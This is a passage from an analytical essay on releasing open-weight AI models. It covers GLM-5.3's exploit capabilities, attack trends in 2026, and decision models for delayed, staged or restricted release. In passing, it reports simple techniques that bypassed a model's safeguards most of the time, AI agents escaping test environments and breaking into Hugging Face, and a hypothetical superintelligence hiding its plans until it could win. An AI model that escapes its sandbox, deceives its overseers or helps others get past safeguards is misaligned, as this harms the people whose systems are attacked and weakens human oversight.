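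Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine out of ten in a similar but not identical test. The same article reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent.

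GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak even before anyone modified the weights. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests for Anthropic in which simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an interest in a comparison that favors its products, but Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. Z.AI's two weeks of review did not produce a model that reliably refuses to help attackers.

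Estimates of the lag still differ. In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model so far and, according to AsiaOne, put it about four months behind the leading US systems. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry and Jaeho Lee published on 16 October for the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a longer lag. The two groups used different sets of tests. Maintainers are so far behind that either lag would leave them too little time to fix software before attackers reach it.

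### The Firefox experiment

Open-source projects often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit a flaw during that gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model succeeded against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a prepared web page would have given an attacker access to files on the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

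Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, but only after the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and early tests. Spread over six versions, the total is nearly $18,000 each, which would deter most amateurs. But the preparation has to happen only once, so if one group pays for it and shares the result, the next attacker pays about $1,000.

These costs are relevant to Lambert's argument that few people could afford to run a model like Mythos. He was imagining a model with about 8 trillion parameters, while GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Attackers may also avoid paying for computing, since the Japanese institute mentions reports of criminals running open models on cloud systems they had broken into.

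A similar attempt on Chrome failed after the researchers spent about another $100,000. They don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also don't claim to know whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

Epoch sells no competing model. Its experiment also helped Firefox's users, because the attacks on the most recent versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Firefox's maker, Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October. None of the companies that hosted GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.AI, blocked any of the work. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and a criminal could describe an attack the same way.

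### Attacks in autumn 2026

Public agencies reported a sharp rise in attacks soon after the release. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

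Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of data breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reports in *Double Trouble* (2026). It had received fewer than 200 a month in the spring, so the daily rate had risen about eightfold or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

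These agencies want organisations to improve their security, so they have some reason to sound alarming. The NCSC's statement is more convincing because it is fairly restrained.

The number of known flaws also grew. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent, which suggests that the typical flaw has not become more likely to be used in an attack. But at that rate, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded by mid-November, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025.

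### How much of the rise came from GLM-5.3

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having contributed to the rise in attacks. Z.AI released the weights at the end of August, the NCSC dates the rise from September, and the Japanese figures had jumped by October. But several other things happened in the same months, and none of the agencies' figures separates attacks that used GLM-5.3 from the rest.

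The NCSC mentioned both cheap open models and illicitly resold access to models in general, so some of the attackers may have been using closed models. CAISI found that Kimi K3, another open model from a different Chinese developer, scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, higher than GLM-5.2. Before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out, researchers at the company Dream had already found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

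Defenders also contributed to these increases. Anthropic, Z.AI and others were searching for flaws on a huge scale, so more flaws became public and attackers had more patches to study. Reported breaches may also have risen partly because victims looked harder after so many warnings. Closer looking alone probably wouldn't produce an eightfold increase in half a year, but an attack on one supplier could also raise the count sharply if hundreds of its customers filed reports at once.

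Suppose that half of the additional attacks used open models, that 40 percent of those used GLM-5.3, and that a quarter of the GLM-5.3 attacks would have failed with any other tool the attacker could get. The release would then account for 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5 percent, of the rise. Nobody has measured these shares, and if they were 80, 75 and 50 percent instead, the release would account for 30 percent of the rise.

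The last share, the marginal risk, is especially hard to observe. Providers can report the misuse they notice on hosted models, but people investigating an attack made with GLM-5.3 may have only the attack itself as evidence. Public cases therefore probably understate the misuse of open models compared with closed ones.

### How defenders used the models

The best-known defensive use involved GLM-5.2. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Axios, Hugging Face investigated the breach with GLM-5.2 after the safeguards on leading US models had prevented them from helping. An investigator has to examine malicious code and reconstruct an attack, which can look very much like planning one. GLM-5.2 didn't refuse, which made it useful for this work but also dangerous.

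The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about what this case proves. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that systems that stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI called that overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, which hospitals can't do. Neither position is surprising, since Delangue's company earns its money from open models and Papadatos's organisation exists to reduce AI risks. The slow patching of log4j supports Papadatos's point for ordinary organisations. But an open model did help Hugging Face in a real emergency when closed models didn't.

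Z.AI also offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This could help projects that nobody else is checking, but many maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. A model that writes and tests good patches would help them more than one that only reports more flaws. The Japanese institute suggests an easier way to use its results, which is for organisations to check which known flaws an open model can exploit and consider patching those sooner. The institute hasn't tested whether this works.

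### Lambert's second thoughts

Lambert made his best-known claim about GLM-5.3 after the weights had been public for more than a month. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and argued that even if Mythos itself had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought attacks would have increased faster, but without reaching a completely new level of danger.

Within weeks, there was a run of critical flaws that some people called "Black October", and Lambert returned to the subject on 30 October. He largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and disruptive change in how people maintain software, and he gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability. In his view, technology companies were having to work much harder, but public infrastructure had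 not failed.

His position is more reasonable than the phrase that made it famous. The NCSC described faster and cheaper attacks of familiar kinds, which is close to what both he and Brockman expected, although they were on opposite sides of the argument. People can agree about the likely number of attacks and still disagree about whether to call the result "fine" or a serious threat.

### Which predictions the evidence can test

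Anthropic was right that the ability to build exploits would soon spread. An open model came close to Mythos Preview on several tests less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced, which was near the early end of the range implied by AISI's lag figure. Lambert was right that open developers could stay fairly close to the frontier in a narrow field like coding, but the lag here was shorter than the 6 to 18 months he had called a good balance in April.

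Chmura's forecast also looks right so far. If good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks the NCSC saw, many probably exploited weaknesses that organisations could already have fixed. Brockman's forecast of faster attacks also fits the figures, though they can't show how much of the change open models caused.

Wiblin and Lambert's larger disagreement, over whether the result would be a "disaster" or "more or less fine", remains open. Both were talking about Mythos reaching attackers in April, which didn't happen. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos to look for flaws, so neither a quiet autumn nor a terrible one would have shown whether Wiblin was right about April.

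Neither of them said what would count as a disaster, or by when it would happen. A testable version might be that within a year of the release, an attack that depended on an open model would cause at least $10 billion in losses. Even then, three months would be a short test. Suppose one person thinks the chance of such an attack is 50 percent a year and another thinks it is 1 percent. The first would expect three months to pass without an attack 84 percent of the time, and the second 99.7 percent of the time. Three months without one should therefore shift the odds toward the second view by a factor of only about 1.2. A full year without one would shift them by a factor of about two.

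If the first person's estimate were 10 percent instead, it would take about seven years without a disaster to shift the odds that far. By then GLM-5.3 will be obsolete, and if a disaster happens, the attackers will probably have used a newer model.

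## Comparing release, delay and restricted access

A developer has to decide whether to publish software now, publish it later or keep some control over who uses it, years before learning which forecast was right. A short calculation can show which facts the decision depends on, even when some of them are unknown.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a developer is thinking of holding back a finished model for a while. The calculation needs six quantities:

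- b, the benefit users would get from the release each month
- m, the length of the delay in months
- p, the probability that an immediate release leads to a disaster
- L, the loss if it does
- r, the share of the expected loss that waiting would remove, for example because people use the time to repair vulnerable software
- c, the chance that someone else releases an equivalent model during the delay.

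Waiting costs users b × m. An immediate release has an expected loss of p × L, and waiting removes a share r of that, but only if nobody else releases an equivalent first. Waiting therefore pays when

r(1 − c)pL > bm

Here is an example with invented numbers. Let b be $20 million, m two months, p 0.1 percent and r 0.3.

| Loss in a disaster (L) | Chance of an equivalent release (c) | Waiting saves | Waiting costs | Better choice |
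|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0 | $30 million | $40 million | Release |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $300 million | $40 million | Wait |
| $1 trillion | 50% | $150 million | $40 million | Wait |
| $1 trillion | 90% | $30 million | $40 million | Release |

If c is zero, the decision changes when L exceeds about $133 billion. A developer may know b to within a factor of two, but past losses provide very little information about how large the worst one could be. Two careful people could therefore agree on everything except L and make opposite choices.

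Someone who is unsure about L should use the probability-weighted average of its possible values, not the most likely one. If there is a 90 percent chance that a disaster would cost $100 billion and a 10 percent chance that it would cost $1 trillion, the average is $190 billion. Waiting then saves $57 million, which is more than waiting costs, although release would be the better choice if L were known to be $100 billion.

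The best delay may be longer than two months. Suppose each month of waiting removes 16 percent of the remaining risk, or about 0.3 of the original risk over two months. With L at $1 trillion and c at zero, the first month saves $160 million and each later month saves less. The twelfth saves about $24 million, but the thirteenth saves slightly under $20 million, which is less than it costs, so the best delay is a year. Few developers of open models could expect to go a year without a rival catching up.

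A rival's release also lowers the cost of waiting for users, who can use the rival's model in the meantime. If a rival has a 90 percent chance of releasing during the delay, and would do so halfway through on average, the expected cost of waiting falls from $40 million to $22 million. Waiting is then slightly better even in the last row of the table. But the company that waits may lose those users for good, so a company that puts its own revenue in place of b will tend to release too early.

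For most software, the uncertainty doesn't change the decision. For example, no plausible values of p and L would justify holding back a text editor for two months. The calculation is most useful for separating these easy cases from the few in which a developer needs to think hard about L, r and c.

### The value of keeping the choice open

Waiting can also reveal whether a release is a good idea at all. Suppose a model would bring its users $500 million in benefits over its lifetime. Its developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance it is harmless and a 10 percent chance it has a dangerous ability, which would cause $3 billion in losses. Releasing it now is worth $500 million − 0.1 × $3 billion, or $200 million on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit comparison favours release.

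Suppose that two months of testing, at a cost to users of $40 million, would show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer would then release it only if it was harmless, for an expected value of 0.9 × $460 million, or $414 million. That is more than double the expected value of releasing at once, even though releasing at once would have been better than never releasing. Waiting would remain the better choice unless the tests missed more than roughly five in six dangerous models.

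The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied decisions such as whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows its value. OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Clearing it now removes the choice, while waiting lets the owner clear it later. The gain from being able to learn before making an irreversible decision is called quasi-option value.

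*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applied similar reasoning to business investment. It concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The original results covered all-or-nothing choices, and later economists doubted whether they held when people could choose how much to invest. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that they usually do. This matters for software because a developer can often release only part of a project, or release it only to some people.

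Waiting has no value if nobody learns anything from it. In the example, two months without useful tests would cut the average value of the release from $200 million to $160 million. Waiting also has no value if the developer would publish regardless of the test results, perhaps because the company has already announced a date. And if someone else is certain to release an equivalent model next week, the losses will happen anyway, so the developer's choice makes little difference.

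Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending that might be wasted but allows warming that nobody can undo. Similarly, a security tool released two months late can't protect a hospital that criminals attacked in the first month.

It is unclear how much quasi-option value matters in practice. The OECD cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than estimating the forest's ordinary values correctly. A developer with a spare week should probably use it to improve estimates of harm and benefit before trying anything more elaborate.

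### When any one developer can release

The chance c depends on other developers' judgement. Suppose that a kind of model is too dangerous to release, that ten developers could each build one, and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. It can happen even when all ten want what is best for everyone and make careful, unbiased estimates, because the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a few rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but hadn't.

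Developers who rely on the same tests will tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are identical, the chance of a wrong release falls back to 10 percent, but when one happens, all ten developers release.

One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues propose is for developers to share their evidence and discuss it before anyone acts. This takes time, developers may not know who else is working on the same thing, and the evidence can be dangerous to share. Developers may also still disagree after seeing all the same evidence.

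A developer can instead demand a wider margin of safety because others face the same choice. In one version of the paper's model, a lone developer should go ahead whenever the estimated value of a release is above zero. With two developers, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation. The developers don't need to communicate, but they have to guess how many others there are, and the method works poorly if the others don't use it.

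They can also defer to a vote or an institution. If the ten developers released only when at least six judged the model safe, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 65 percent to about 1 in 7,000, assuming their mistakes were independent and everyone obeyed the result. Molecular biologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause experiments with recombinant DNA until a conference the following year could agree on safety guidelines. But a vote among people able to build a model leaves out the people the model might harm, and probably also those who thought it too dangerous to build. National laws don't fully solve the problem either, because the most permissive country can then decide for everyone.

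Giving every participant a veto would only reverse the problem. If ten reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting to a good release, at least one will block it about 65 percent of the time.

Deferring to others can also prevent worthwhile disclosures. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against publishing. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would slow progress in most fields. Bostrom and colleagues concede that acting alone may historically have done more good than harm, but add that people may remember its successes better than its failures.

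The objection is convincing for ordinary software, where a mistaken release usually does limited damage and a habit of asking permission would stop many good projects. It is weaker for the few releases that could cause a very large loss, since no later success by the same developer can undo such a loss. One reader of the post suggested that people think independently but act together. A developer can get independent views by having several outsiders write down their opinions before they see one another's.

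### Staged release

A staged release is a middle option between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Developers give more users access at each step and hold a review before the next. OpenAI made the method well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that came in four sizes. It published the smallest with its first announcement, larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, it shared models with research partners. The company's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps allowed time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

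OpenAI said in August that its plan for the largest version could still change in response to a partner's findings or misuse of the version it had just released. A review between stages is of little use if the developer would go on to the next stage whatever the results.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although it couldn't be aware of every threat. It had also learned that text from larger models was harder to detect, and that detectors trained on such text worked better. These findings were useful, but the lack of visible misuse may have been because GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous, or because people misused it where OpenAI couldn't see.

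According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI's policy, but later decided against it. In the calculation, c was high and the expected loss was probably small, so with hindsight the delay achieved little directly.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, gave a different justification, telling MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating some. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual process but questioned the fanfare. It is sensible to practise a procedure while the stakes are low, but a well-publicised warning about harm that never occurs makes people discount the next one. In 2026, *Claude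 Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compared Anthropic's handling of its new model to OpenAI's promotion of GPT-2.

Staged release is much better at finding common faults than rare misuse. If a fault affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 users has a 95 percent chance of revealing it. If only one user in a million is dangerous, the same trial would almost certainly not include one. Releasing smaller models first can also miss a dangerous ability that appears only at the largest size.

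Release stages have become shorter as competition has grown. The Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights 11 days later (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Eleven days is long enough to catch obvious faults, but not to prepare for a dangerous new ability.

### Early access for defenders

A developer can give access first to users whose work will make others safer, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic worried its Mythos model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Limiting access to organisations such as Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco gave them time to fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

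Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, announced about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. The first group had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similarly capable models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before attackers get an equivalent model and before the developer opens access to everyone. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this:

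μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Each side's average time to finish is 1 divided by its rate. For simplicity, the formula assumes that each side's chance of finishing at any moment stays constant until it finishes, whatever has happened so far.

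If defenders and attackers each need five months on average (μ = λ = 2.4), a five-month head start works about 43 percent of the time. Doubling the head start to ten months raises this only to 49 percent, because attackers will often have found a substitute by then. If defenders instead work twice as fast, a five-month head start works 63 percent of the time. In one of Commey's own examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so even an unlimited head start has only a 1-in-9 chance of working.

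This suggests Anthropic could do more good by helping people install patches than by keeping Mythos restricted for longer. The company seems to agree. It wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, reporting and patching flaws, and that it would shift its support towards that work. By November, open-source maintainers still hadn't patched most of the flaws reported to them, so many projects had yet to benefit from the head start.

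Restricted access also reached only a small share of those likely to need it. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best cyber tools, but in June it had about 200 partners. It chose them well, since it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But a private company decided who got help first, and the organisations left out had no way to appeal.

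Project Glasswing was easier for Anthropic than it would be for an open developer, because Anthropic had no plan to publish the weights and could extend the restriction at any time. A developer who intends to publish has to commit to a date or to conditions, such as the release of certain patches. Commey recommends conditions, because people aren't necessarily safer once a set date has passed.

### Whom hosted access holds back

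A hosted service keeps the developer's controls in place, but it doesn't delay everyone equally. Suppose that, without an open release, a government's hackers have a 90 percent chance of getting an equivalent model within a year, by theft or by using a rival's, while a volunteer maintainer has a 30 percent chance and a casual criminal has a 5 percent chance. An open release would raise all three chances to 100 percent, adding 10 percentage points for the hackers, 70 for the maintainer and 95 for the criminal.

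Commey makes this argument in general form. The single value c in the simple calculation obscures large differences between people, and restriction can hold back poor defenders more than rich attackers. Restriction is still a strong defence against casual criminals, who have few other ways to get a capable model. Whether it is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm each group of attackers would do and how much good the defenders would do.

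Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 44 percent, early access for defenders followed by open release in 31 percent, permanently controlled access in 18 percent, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. Commey chose the ranges of assumptions to illustrate the argument, so these shares are not probabilities. When he narrowed or widened the ranges, the share for controlled access varied from 8 to 32 percent. Reasonable people can therefore reach different answers, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one policy in general.

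Hosted services can also fail legitimate users in an emergency. After an attack on its systems, Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker to analyse, but hosted models refused to examine the attack. The company later recommended keeping safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted model ready on one's own machines for work that the hosted models refuse. That seems a fair compromise for large organisations, but a small charity is unlikely to have the machines or the staff.

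A developer can choose a middle option between hosting a model and releasing it openly by letting only approved users download the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend this, or staged release, for models whose risk is tolerable only with extra precautions, and suspension for models that cross a red line. Approved users can study and adapt the model in much the same way as an open one. But any of them can leak the weights, and the developer cannot recall them after a leak, just as it cannot after an open release. If each of 200 recipients has an independent 1-in-200 chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent.

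### Waiting until society is prepared

The forum post *Thoughts on open source AI* proposes publishing a model's weights only once defences against its harms are in place, instead of on a fixed date. The developer, or an outside body, would first work out what new harms the model makes possible and tell those who could prevent them. If the model can write convincing personalised scam messages, its release might wait for a free tool that detects them reliably. Seger and colleagues similarly suggest that a model too dangerous to open at first may become safe as society grows more resilient.

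The idea usefully turns a general quarrel about openness into a practical question about a particular harm. If that harm turns out to be imaginary, the developer can publish immediately. But its author only about half endorsed it, partly because evaluators may miss some harms and a later invention could make a released model dangerous.

Readers also objected that the list of possible harms has no end, so a strict evaluator might never approve anything. They added that small developers couldn't afford the evaluation, and that nobody would have much reason to prepare, since the release would be delayed until they were ready. The author suggested fining companies that took too long to prepare, but it is unclear whom a government would fine for a lack of protection against epidemics.

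In the simple calculation, m has no upper limit under this plan, so the losses from waiting can grow indefinitely while other developers catch up. The plan works best when a few identifiable organisations can fix a specific weakness within months. For a harm with no plausible defence, the plan amounts to a ban, which may be right but has to be justified separately.

### Smaller precautions for ordinary code

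Most programmers will never release anything that calls for such measures, but they can use simpler versions of the same ideas, such as leaving out the most dangerous part. Someone who writes a program that looks for weak passwords can publish the part that warns administrators and omit the part that uses those passwords to log in to other machines.

Suppose the program is worth $100 million to its users and has a 1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 billion disaster, for an expected harm of $10 million. If the login feature accounts for 3 percent of the benefit but half of the risk, leaving it out costs users $3 million and prevents $5 million in expected losses. A skilled attacker could write the missing feature, so the actual reduction in losses depends on how much of the risk comes from people who couldn't. The developer can also add the feature later.

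Safe defaults often burden users even less, since the feature stays available to anyone who turns it on. If log4j's maintainers had shipped their 2013 feature switched off, far fewer systems would have been open to attack in 2021. Mirai could take over so many cameras because their makers didn't require buyers to change the factory password. Defaults mainly prevent accidents and discourage casual misuse, because a determined user can change them. Commey's test for removable safeguards in models also applies to defaults, which are worthwhile if the misuse they deter would do more harm than the trouble they cause honest users.

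When someone finds a flaw in existing software, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainers privately, gives them a set time to fix the flaw, and then publishes the details. *Thoughts on open source AI* describes how Google handled an attack on SHA-1, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. SHA-1 had too many users to warn them all privately, so Google announced that the attack worked but waited 90 days before publishing enough detail for others to repeat it.

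The deadline gives maintainers a reason to act, and publication lets other people learn from the flaw. But a fixed period doesn't suit every project. Ninety days may be plenty for a company with a security team but far too short for a volunteer with hundreds of unread reports. If attackers are already using the flaw, even a week of secrecy may be too long, because users who knew about it could switch the software off. Maintainers also need a private place to write the patch.

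### Questions for an afternoon

A small project can't estimate p and L with any confidence. Its members can still look for signs that a release needs more thought, and a few hours is enough to answer these questions:

1. What is the worst thing one hostile user could do with this, and what is the worst thing a fault could do if a million people relied on it?
2. Which existing tools already allow the same harm, and how much easier would ours make it?
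3. Is one feature responsible for most of the danger, and could we leave it out or switch it off by default?
4. If we waited a month, what would we learn, who would use the time to prepare, and what would users lose?
5. Is anyone else about to publish something equivalent, and have we asked them what worries them?
6. Has someone outside the project, preferably someone it could harm, told us what they think?
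7. How can a stranger report a flaw privately, and who will fix it if the main developer is ill?
8. What answer to any of these questions would make us change our plans?

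## Acting before the first disaster or after it

A developer can hold back its own model, but only a government can stop every developer in a country from publishing one. Governments could restrict open releases before any of the worst predicted harms occurs, or wait until one does.

The blogger Scott Alexander expects open models to do serious harm, but he argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) that people who share that fear should wait.

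### Alexander's argument for waiting

Alexander calls himself neutral about open weights. He likes that they let people own their AI instead of using it on a company's terms, but he doubts that society can allow them forever. His argument has four steps:

1. Harm from open models will grow gradually. Before AI makes bioterrorists a thousand times more effective, it will make them twice as effective.
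2. A small disaster will therefore come before a large one. It might be a few billion dollars of damage from hacking, or an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one.
3. Governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly once one has happened, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during COVID-19. They would then ban open models.
4. Campaigning for a ban before that would fail, because open models have powerful and sincere supporters. It would also use up political support that the campaigners need for other causes.

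He concludes that people worried about AI should publish an honest prediction, leave the response to governments, and save their effort for dangers that arrive without warning.

Alexander's main example of such a danger is an AI takeover. A superintelligent AI that wanted to seize power would hide its plans until it was sure of winning, so there would be no small disaster to learn from. Learning how to make such systems safe could also take years. He doesn't think this justifies a campaign against open weights, because the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. If developers had learned to make the closed models safe, they would have those months to prepare for dangerous open models.

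He also raises the strongest objection to his argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack after AI makes attacks twice as effective but before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He replies that better tools would probably make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm governments.

### Does a small disaster come first?

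Past losses from hacking support Alexander's argument. Suppose a $1 billion loss would make governments act, and losses follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.74, the value Henderson and colleagues found for victim counts. Losses above $1 billion would then be about 166 times as common as losses above $1 trillion, so the first loss above $1 billion would have a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding $1 trillion.

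Governments may need more than one warning before they act. NotPetya cost perhaps $10 billion, and the United States blamed Russia and indicted Russian officers, but Mimikatz, an open-source tool used in the attack, stayed on the internet. If governments acted only after ten losses above $1 billion, the chance that at least one of the ten exceeded $1 trillion would be about 6 percent.

The first disaster is also a poor guide to the size of the next. With the same exponent, a loss that breaks the record has an 18 percent chance of being at least ten times the old record and a 3 percent chance of being at least a hundred times. A government that plans for something only slightly worse than last time could be badly unprepared.

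Biological attacks are a harder case for Alexander, because there are so few of them. He points out that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of non-state bioterrorism incidents is zero. Getting from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine more doublings. If attempts happen at random, the chance that none occurs in that period depends on how fast AI improves and how often people try:

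| Time for AI to double an attack's effectiveness | Noticed attempts per year | Chance of no warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.5 | 1% |
| 3 months | 0.5 | 32% |
| 3 months | 1 | 11% |
| 3 months | 2 | 1% |

These rates are invented, but they show that Alexander's reply matters. If better tools make attempts four times as frequent, a warning becomes very likely even with fast progress. But an attempt is a warning only if somebody notices it and learns that the attacker used an open model. An attacker who runs a model at home leaves no records with a provider, so investigators might never find out.

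Contagious diseases may not get worse gradually either. If each infected person infects 0.9 others on average, an outbreak that starts with ten cases ends after about 100. If each infects 1.1 others, the outbreak could eventually infect about 18 percent of the population unless people slow it down. A small improvement in an attacker's methods could therefore turn a failure that few people notice into an epidemic.

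### Do governments react in time?

The events of 2026 give Alexander's third step mixed support. After several incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, the US government set up a voluntary safety review for the most capable models. But *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that the review apparently excludes open models, partly because of an industry campaign. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the government still hadn't published the review's framework and that it was unclear which models the review covered.

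Johnson (2026) reported in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* that President Trump defended a light approach to regulation in September, after a series of hacks by AI agents. His main concern was that China might overtake the United States. The hacks did far less damage than the disaster Alexander has in mind, so a more damaging one could still change people's views.

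Governments can also react quickly to the wrong problem. Soon after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, US officials threatened sanctions. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes their reason, that Moonshot had copied American technology through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Sanctions for copying might not protect anyone from misuse.

Even a fast and sensible response does less for an open model than for a hosted one, because no order can switch off weights that people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its hosted models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

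A ban after the first disaster would stop later releases, but attackers would still have the model that caused it, and they could train it further or give it better tools. This weakens Alexander's argument more than the rarity of bioterrorism does. Waiting is safe only if the model that causes a small disaster can't also be used to cause a large one.

Alexander's fourth step is more convincing, but it is advice to campaigners. A company that quietly decides against publishing a dangerous model doesn't use up anyone's political support. Officials can also prepare without banning anything. For example, they could agree now on which test results would require websites to remove a model, rather than start debating this after a disaster.

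### Precaution and ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues reject waiting for a first disaster before acting when the possible harm is ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. People can learn from an ordinary disaster, but after ruin they would have no chance to apply the lesson. Small chances of ruin also add up. If each release had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing ruin, the chance of surviving 2,000 releases would be about 14 percent.

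Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle only to irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. In those cases, they want whoever proposes an action to prove that it is safe. They think genetically modified crops qualify, but that nuclear accidents are generally too local.

The usual objection to the precautionary principle is that it can forbid almost anything. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that precautions create risks too, so a strict rule against risk would forbid both an action and the precautions against it. Limiting the principle to risks of ruin partly answers this objection. But most scientific bodies consider approved genetically modified crops no riskier than conventional ones, so what the principle forbids still depends heavily on who decides that ruin is possible.

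Most software clearly can't cause ruin. The losses from a model that is good at hacking would probably be recoverable, even if enormous. The principle is a much stronger argument against publishing a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar worry through mathematics. His "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), starts from the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to

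C^(−η)

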